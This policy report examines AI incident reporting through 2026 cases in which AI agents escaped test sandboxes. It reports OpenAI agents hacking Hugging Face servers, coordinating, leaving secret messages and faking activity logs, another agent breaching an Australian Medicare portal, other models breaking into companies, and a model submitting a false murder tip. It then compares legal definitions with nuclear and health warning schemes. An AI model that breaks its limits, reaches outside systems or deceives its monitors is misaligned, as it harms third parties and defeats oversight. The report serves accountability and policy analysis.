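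Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team, working with its own AI agents, had detected and stopped it before the two companies connected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. The talk dated OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report did. In both accounts, the discovery came on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that they no longer worked. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server, so the two companies might eventually have made the connection without that request.

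The earlier alerts are more troubling. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent use the internet without permission. In early July the responders knew that a server was compromised, but the managers in charge of incident response did not realise that agents were using it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of these signals. However, its staff were judging a kind of event that most of them had probably never seen.

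OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained live credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. The agents also used accounts on four other services, according to an update OpenAI published on 28 July. This was a serious breach for Hugging Face, though the agents had enough access to do much more damage and were mainly looking for test answers.

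The response was almost entirely private. Each company cleaned up its own systems, and OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its findings. Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, which Fortune (2026) said read like science fiction. OpenAI also let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk. The researchers spent six days on site and found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated with one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

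Public authorities became involved later. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) report that OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta do not give the date of the notice, and they think it unclear whether the law required one.

### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, and nobody had noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States), it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a portal that publishes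 statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, takes security tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's reporting, notes that the email was five paragraphs long and ended with "Best". OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information.

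The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began investigating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, 15 September, when the agency also told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The agency could call on a security centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI had written to a different address. The round-the-clock contact points in the nuclear conventions are meant to prevent such delays.

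Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public around 23 September. He ordered a forensic investigation and expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case has strengthened its plans for an AI safety law in 2027. The tabled messages show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

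OpenAI apologised within days. It said it had planned to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In July, it had published preliminary findings on Hugging Face the day after making the connection. One likely reason it moved faster then is that Hugging Face had already gone public, whereas in August only OpenAI knew about the Medicare portal.

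The delay mattered even if no patient data leaked. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw in mid-September, so it had apparently stayed open for nearly three months, and anyone else who found it could have exploited it. OpenAI could have warned the agency about the flaw before finishing its investigation.

### Two developers and one outside tester

Google's and Anthropic's main incidents both originated with Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. Its test environment was supposed to have no internet access but did. In May, Google's Gemini model had to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and it broke into three real companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped when it recognised what it had done.

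Irregular says it notified all the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the intrusions publicly on 18 September, and only because the Wall Street Journal had asked, according to Fischer and Presta. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google also said it had made sure the three companies knew, but Google gave no date. If Google told them promptly, its public silence did them little harm, and Irregular had already told the other developers whose tests had the same fault, but outsiders had no way to check this.

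Anthropic published much sooner. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, it announced that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. In at least one case, according to TechSpot, the model took credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic has not named the organisations.

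The prompts had described the test environment to the models as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, and a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and the tester had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A reporting rule for such tests would need to specify whether the developer or the tester must warn the victim.

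The first review was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records to save time, and the search missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August while assembling records for METR, and they revealed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Quick disclosures will often be wrong in this way, but it is better to correct them later than to delay them.

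The International Bar Association reports that Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that watches a model's actions and blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, sent Anthropic an oversight letter. In August, Meta disclosed a similar incident involving Irregular and said it was investigating.

Public bodies can also cause such incidents. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in this case had deliberately given the model internet access.

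### Visa applications and a murder tip

Anthropic next disclosed that one of its models had filled in the US State Department's public visa application form once in May and 19 times in August, behaviour that hardly resembled hacking. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that in late September Anthropic discovered incidents involving government systems, and that it told the State Department about the applications on 8 October. The department had processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems.

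On 18 July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found it in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator.

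These were probably the least harmful of the cases, yet they drew the strongest response from Washington. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, called the use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent" and told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It said this was "not optional", although the administration had until then relied on voluntary commitments. The statement did not specify a penalty for noncompliance. Curi and colleagues attribute the change partly to the number of incidents by October. The fact that a federal department was among those affected probably also mattered.

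Anthropic published its report late on 9 October, naming the Philadelphia case but not the State Department. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. The false tip shows why even harmless cases need a warning. If the website had passed the tip on, detectives might have spent days investigating it, and only Anthropic could have told them that an AI had made it up.

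### The cases side by side

All dates in the table are in 2026. The third column shows when the developer learned of the incident.

| Case | Happened | Developer learned | Notice to those affected | Made public | Country of developer / victim | Who responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July; Hugging Face already knew of the break-in | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | US / US | Both companies, CrowdStrike; later the EU AI Office, as investigator |
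| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, read on 11 September | Around 23 September, by the prime minister | US / Australia | Services Australia, OpenAI; later a government taskforce |
| Gemini at three companies | May | Late July, from Irregular | Unknown | 18 September | US / unknown | Google, Irregular |
| Claude models at outside organisations | First three unknown; fourth in January | First three by 30 July; fourth in August | Unknown | First three on 30 July; fourth unknown | US / unknown | Anthropic, Irregular |
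| Claude visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | US / US | Anthropic, State Department, White House task force |
| Claude tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Unknown, probably late September | 7 October | 9 October | US / US | Anthropic, Philadelphia police |

Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed its incident before the developer did. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police learned of theirs from the company whose agent had caused the incident, and the State Department seems to have as well. It is unknown whether any of the companies whose systems Gemini and Claude entered noticed. An agent that reads some files and leaves, or submits a plausible form, is much harder for its victim to detect than Chernobyl's fallout was for Sweden, and most of the evidence stays in the developer's records.

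Developers often searched those records only after something prompted them to. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it was reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic announced its first three cases within days of OpenAI's statement. If Hugging Face's security team had been less alert, several of these incidents might still be unknown, which suggests that others remain undiscovered. All the developers in the table are American, but this may reflect differences in who has searched and published more than differences in whose agents cause accidents.

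Notice came nine days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face, but took 81 days in Philadelphia and 84 days in Australia. Most of this time passed before the developer knew anything had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic seems to have told the police within about two weeks of finding the false tip. But in the Medicare case, OpenAI held its findings for at least 29 days. A strict deadline running from discovery would have shortened that delay considerably, but the others only a little. Closer monitoring of agents while they run would probably have saved more time.

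No public authority discovered any of the incidents in the table or directed efforts to stop the agents. Governments were involved as victims, as recipients of reports and, later, as investigators or critics. The companies and specialists they chose provided the technical help. That was enough for incidents of this size, in which the developer could shut down its own model and had strong reasons to cooperate once the facts were public.

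Only one incident in the table, the Medicare breach, certainly crossed a border, though some of the unnamed organisations may also be outside the United States. One confirmed case is weak evidence for a treaty. However, the warning worked worst in that case, even though the United States and Australia are close allies and Australia has a capable cyber security agency.

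## What counts as an AI incident

A nuclear accident that matters to other countries involves a release of radioactive material, which instruments can measure whether or not the operator admits to it. Scientists traced the ruthenium-106 detected in 2017 to the southern Urals this way, despite Russian denials. Governments can rarely disagree for long about whether a release happened, though they can still disagree about whether it is significant for neighbouring countries.

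AI incidents have no common physical sign. A misbehaving agent logs in, downloads files and fills in forms just as a well-behaved one does. The visa applications that Anthropic's model sent to the US State Department were a problem because nobody had wanted them sent, which an official could not have known from the form. The possible harms also vary far more than those of radiation, and include a break-in, a fraud, a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, and thousands of unfair decisions about job applicants.

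In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Definitions of "hazard" also differ. Wei and Heim use it for a flaw in a system, which may never have any effect, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses it for events that could lead to harm.

Loose wording can delay a reporting law for years. In 2022 the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

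### Definitions that start from harm

The OECD published the broadest of the main official definitions in 2024. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm.

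The OECD definition covers accidents during training and testing because it includes "development", and it covers misuse of a system that works perfectly because it includes "use". The harm need not be serious, since the OECD has a separate category for serious incidents. This breadth suits a body that collects statistics, and the definition creates no legal duties. But it is far too broad to trigger an international warning, since a chatbot's bad advice about a rash could count as an incident.

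The European Union's AI Act has a similar structure but requires much worse outcomes. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a "serious incident" is any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
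- "serious harm to property or the environment".

Almost any fault satisfies the opening words of the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance gives misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples. It is harder to tell which outcomes qualify. A disruption to critical infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious, so on a literal reading a power cut that engineers repair by the evening may not count. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the draft would also limit the fundamental rights category to significant, large-scale interference, such as discrimination by a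 recruitment tool.

For frontier models, the relevant duty is in Article 55, which requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) presume that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission also interprets "serious incidents" to include cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention. Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding, but according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

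The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for these models, which OpenAI signed in 2025. Serious incidents under the code include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks or the copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Hennis (2026) observes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the code mentions near misses three times, while the Act never mentions them. Developers who sign the code must consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures, but need not report them.

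### One definition in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the term four meanings:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
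- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

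Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed. This is especially odd for stolen weights, because the theft of a frontier model injures nobody on the day it happens. The danger lies in what the thief does with the model later, and the consequences may well be in the news before the law requires a report.

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition. The New York State Assembly (2026) text, which amended the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same four clauses. New York's governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety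 Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. Companies therefore don't have to work with three different definitions, but all three states share any gap in California's.

### Control incidents

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance refers throughout to "super intelligence" or "SI", the term US agencies now use for advanced AI. It defines an SI agent as a system that can take in information and act autonomously in pursuit of a goal, typically a generative model with software that gives it tools. The system need not be far more intelligent than any human, which is what "super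 intelligence" usually means elsewhere.

The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach limits set by the operator, whether "explicit or implicit". The limits can be policies, controls or security measures, and must serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

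"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the guidance does not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The term is harder to apply when the instructions are loose. Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip while carrying out tasks it had been told to invent, so it had been asked for something similar, though not for a false tip. The word "implicit" probably settles this case, since no sensible operator would have allowed the tip, but people could still disagree about what an operator would have allowed.

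The same guidance defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Wei and Heim use the term for an event that could have caused harm but did not. The difference would matter to anyone compiling reports from several countries. In early July, OpenAI's agents took over a server inside the company's own network, before any of them had reached Hugging Face. That was already a control incident under the agencies' definition but a near miss under Wei and Heim's.

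The agencies also separate control incidents, which originate with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. The Hugging Face breach was both. A human hacker who steals a model's weights causes only a cybersecurity incident, while an agent that makes unauthorised payments, moves machinery or contacts strangers without permission may cause only a control incident.

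Many countries already have emergency teams for cyberattacks, and these could take reports of AI agents that hack. The teams are poorly suited to handling an agent that sends false information through a public form, because no computer needs repair and the victim mainly needs to know that the information is false.

### Four cases under each definition

The definitions differ most in whether they require harm. The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU's definition of a serious incident both do, as do three of the four clauses in the state laws. A control incident requires only that an agent broke its limits in a significant way. An engineer can often check that in the logs on the same day, whereas the full harm may take months to emerge.

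The definitions also differ on models still in training or testing. The OECD and the US agencies include them, and the state laws do so at least in part. Those laws apply to the development of frontier models, and California's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. The AI Act is less clear, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

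Deliberate misuse counts as an incident under the OECD's definition and some of the state clauses, but not under the control-incident definition. Separating an agent's own misbehaviour from an attacker's makes sense for internal safety work, but an accident-response body could not make that distinction at the start. When Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible or whether anybody had sent them. Like the IAEA's emergency centre, an AI body would have to accept reports whatever the cause and determine the cause later.

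The definitions also differ on harm that builds up gradually. The OECD's definition covers it by including a "series of events", while the state laws count only the casualties and damage from "a single incident".

The table applies each definition to two real cases and two hypothetical ones, as if all the laws were already in force.

| Case | OECD | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | US guidance on control incidents |
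|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Incident | Disputed | No, according to California | Yes |
| A model submits visa applications | Hazard at most | No | No | Yes, if the actions were uninstructed and significant |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, and nobody has been hurt so far | Probably a hazard | Unclear under the Act; covered by the Code of Practice | No | No, unless an agent copied them uninstructed |
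| A chatbot slowly harms the mental health of many users | Incident | Yes for serious harm to a person's health; doubtful for milder harm to many | Almost certainly not | Probably not |

No case falls under every definition. The control-incident definition fits the visa applications, which the harm-based laws miss, but it fits the chatbot poorly, because the chatbot may be doing exactly what its operator built it to do. The theft of model weights is the most worrying omission. The state laws exclude it until somebody is hurt, and the agencies' guidance excludes it if the thief is human. A stolen frontier model could be used in any country, so other governments would have good reason to want an early warning.

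Psychological harm is serious, and governments have been slow to track it. In 2023, a chatbot encouraged a Belgian man to end his life. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, cited the case to argue that the UK government should not have to learn of such harms from the news. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech introduced a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, under which the state would also collect reports of chatbot safety incidents.

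Slow harm of this kind is still a poor fit for an accident-response body. There is usually no particular moment to warn a neighbouring country, and doctors and health statisticians are better placed than an emergency desk to see the pattern. A faulty update that drove many users into crisis within a week would be different, because other countries could act on a warning in time.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

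OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The argument against a duty rests on the definition in Article 3(49). Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the breach seems to have caused neither an infringement of fundamental rights nor serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta conclude that the definition arguably does not cover the breach.

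A second argument comes from 张颖's (2026) legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When unreleased AI models come into the law's view"), which contends that the Act's duties presuppose a model on the EU market. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's unreleased model acted alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, so the incident does not properly test this argument. The objection would be strong if an escape involved only unreleased models.

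By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable, though future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches supports their view, and OpenAI would find it awkward to disagree because it signed the Code of Practice, which lists cyberattacks among serious incidents. The case against a duty to report looks stronger on the text of Article 3(49) alone. A signatory would be unwise to rely on that case, since the Commission alone enforces these duties against developers of general-purpose models. A court could still reject the Commission's reading.

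The Commission has not publicly settled the question. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026 and later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews. Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. The office can ask about those subjects whether or not the breach was a serious incident, so the requests do not show which reading it favours.

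OpenAI's other dealings with the AI Office suggest that companies are unsure too. OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, which Hennis finds hard to fit into Article 3(49). According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident"), a Commission spokesperson said the company filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. Hennis suggests that filing is easier because the Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

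California quickly decided that the breach was not reportable under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

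Nobody was injured, so only the deception clause could have applied. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the breach against each part of that clause. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might also have simply used every available means to solve the task. The exception for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception. The requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited.

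KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the firmer view that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That seems to overstate the exception, because SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI was testing hacking.

Later evidence makes California's finding less secure. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, more than two weeks after Snow testified, METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear case of deceiving the developer's monitoring. The state could still maintain, perhaps correctly, that the breach did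 not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. But the clause is flawed because the state needed the results of an investigation to decide whether it was entitled to a three-line report.

### How wide to draw the line

Arnold and Llerena make this a general objection to narrow definitions. A report is supposed to give officials information they lack, so the duty to file one should not depend on facts that only an investigation can establish. If the law requires reports only after mass casualties, the government will also learn little from them that it doesn't already know. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety or security.

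GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The summer's events strongly support the extension to training, testing and internal use, since the agents that entered Hugging Face were taking a test. They also support reporting near misses, at least those as serious as OpenAI's in early July, when warning signs appeared inside the company before the damage outside it.

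The main argument for a narrow definition is that a loose one would produce too many reports. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and some of those attempts would count as control incidents or near misses if "significant" were defined broadly. OpenAI reviewed billions of old agent runs. If one run in a million met a loose definition, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports, compared with the 35 events that the IAEA's system carried in a year. An office that received a thousand mostly trivial reports might well overlook an important one.

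OpenAI's suggestion for strengthening SB 53 falls somewhere in between. OpenAI wants the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's defences "and compromise the third party's confidential information", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This wording would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the one in Australia. It would not cover the visa applications, stolen weights or, because of the "and", an agent that broke into a hospital's systems and shut them down without copying anything. OpenAI had just suffered this kind of incident, so it is understandable that its proposal fits the incident closely, but the proposal is too narrow for other kinds of incident.

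Using different definitions for different purposes would resolve much of the conflict. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a law can cover many events if each report is short, and can reserve the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. The nuclear regime already works roughly like this. A treaty requires reports of releases that could matter across a border, and much smaller events are reported voluntarily. AI developers could log every control incident and near miss, and report those in which an agent reached systems or people outside the company, or in which somebody took a frontier model's weights. These two triggers are probably the closest AI equivalent to a radiation reading, because a developer can usually establish them early, without proving deception or estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

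The comparison has a weakness, because the operator sets the limits that an agent must break for a control incident to be recorded. A company that gives its agents vague instructions and wide permissions will record fewer control incidents than a careful competitor, even if its agents do more damage. The count would therefore be a poor measure of safety, and a definition based only on limits would favour the less careful company. A reporting rule would also need to cover harm to outsiders, whether or not the agent broke its limits.

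The three state laws also miss some dangerous systems because they apply only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents, whose danger depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one device to another) that adapted its strategy as it spread. The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see what others do with it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to the whole chain of companies that put a model to use. Even then, someone who released such a worm on purpose would not report it, and the first notice would have to come from a victim.

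## How severe an incident must be to concern other countries

An event can meet a sensible definition of an AI incident and still not concern any other country. An accident-response body would need a way to identify the few events that foreign governments should hear about. Nuclear safety has a well-known severity scale, and both Truby and OpenAI want common severity levels for AI. But the nuclear scale exists to inform the public, and governments use other means to decide whether to warn one another. Health authorities make that decision using a short list of yes-or-no questions, which is probably the better model for AI warnings.

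### The nuclear scale

Experts from several countries drew up the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990, at the invitation of the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Accidents in the 1980s had attracted worldwide press coverage, and the experts wanted a scale as easy to grasp as those for earthquakes. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) defines seven levels, plus a Level 0 for events without safety significance. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

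For large releases, the manual converts the amount of each radioactive substance into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. The unit is the terabecquerel (TBq), a trillion radioactive decays per second.

| Level | Name | Approximate release to the air, as iodine-131 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | Not used | A member of the public exceeds the annual dose limit |
| 2 | Incident | Not used | A radiotherapy beam hits an electrician working above the ceiling |
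| 3 | Serious incident | Not used | A stray industrial source burns a worker's hand |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to 500 TBq | One person dies of radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500 to 5,000 TBq | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000 to 50,000 TBq | A tank of reprocessing waste explodes |
| 7 | Major accident | Over 50,000 TBq | Chernobyl, 1986 |

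Officials rate an event against three criteria and use the highest result. One is the effect on people and the environment, measured by radiation doses or, for serious accidents, by the size of the release. According to the manual, the release is the better measure for serious accidents because a well-run evacuation keeps doses low without making the accident smaller. Another criterion is damage to the barriers inside a plant. If a reactor core melts but the containment building holds, the event can still reach Level 5 even though nobody outside is hurt.

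The remaining criterion, "defence in depth", covers events in which some safety layers failed but others prevented any harm. Without it, almost every near miss would be rated Level 0. Officials can add a level if the event exposed bad procedures or a poor safety culture, but failed safety layers alone can never take an event above Level 3.

The choice of criterion can change an accident's rating. One of the manual's worked examples closely matches the accident in Goiânia, where scrap collectors broke open a radiotherapy source. The amount released was far too small for Level 4. But a single death from radiation means Level 4 and several deaths add a level, so the four deaths made it Level 5.

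A high rating also doesn't always mean danger abroad. Saunier and colleagues estimated that the unexplained ruthenium-106 release of 2017 was about 250 TBq. The manual counts each terabecquerel of ruthenium-106 as six of iodine-131, so this equals 1,500 TBq of iodine-131, which would put the release at Level 5, the same as Three Mile Island. But the amounts that reached other European countries were harmless. The country where an event happens is responsible for rating it, and no country has acknowledged this one.

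### Fukushima's four ratings

Japan gave the Fukushima accident four provisional ratings in a month. The Government of Japan (2011) explained the grounds for each in a report to the IAEA:

- 11 March, Level 3: The emergency system could no longer inject cooling water into two reactors.
- 12 March, Level 4: After an explosion at one reactor building, the regulator judged that more than 0.1% of the radioactive material in the core had escaped.
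- 18 March, Level 5: The regulator had identified fuel damage at two more reactors and put the release at several percent of the core's contents.
- 12 April, Level 7: New estimates of the total release to the air were far above the boundary for the top level.

METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a notice from Japan's industry ministry, shows the calculation behind Fukushima's final rating. The regulator estimated that the plant had released 130,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 6,100 TBq of caesium-137. INES counts each terabecquerel of caesium-137 as 40 of iodine-131, so the caesium added 244,000 TBq, for a total of about 370,000 TBq. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission estimated 630,000 TBq by working backwards from radiation measurements. On the same conversion, Chernobyl released 5.2 million TBq.

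Fukushima's rating rose from Level 5 to Level 7 partly because Japan changed how it grouped the reactors. According to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011), Japan had previously rated three reactors separately, each at Level 5, and now treated them as one event. A fourth reactor unit kept its own rating of Level 3.

By June the regulator had revised its estimates to 160,000 TBq of iodine and 15,000 TBq of caesium. Together these are equivalent to 760,000 TBq of iodine, twice the April figure, but the accident was still at Level 7. Because each step on the scale is tenfold, errors this large are less likely to change the rating, which helps when early estimates are poor. The drawback is that the top level covers both Fukushima and an accident that released about ten times as much.

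Japan conceded that it should have updated the rating sooner, but that would have been hard in the first days. In *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), the IAEA reconstructed what officials could have known. The loss of cooling clearly meant Level 3. The state of the cores could have meant anything from Level 0 to Level 5, and the release anything from Level 0 to Level 7, so the overall rating was between 3 and 7. The IAEA now suggests announcing such an accident as "at least Level 3" and raising the minimum as facts come in.

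None of this delayed Japan's formal warning. Japan sent its first report under the Early Notification Convention at 16:45 on 11 March, nine minutes after the regulator had established that the cooling system was unusable. The convention, which is four years older than INES, requires countries to report a possible release that could matter to another country, whatever the rating.

Countries use INES voluntarily. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* states that the scale is not a notification system for emergencies and should not trigger emergency action. The IAEA does encourage countries to share events at Level 2 and above, within 24 hours if possible, for the benefit of the public and the technical community. A government that waited for a reliable rating before warning its neighbours would often warn them too late.

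### The four questions for outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement under the World Health Organization (WHO), have a test designed for early decisions. It is a one-page flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. In the long-standing version, WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, a country that detects a worrying event asks:

- Is the public health impact serious?
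- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

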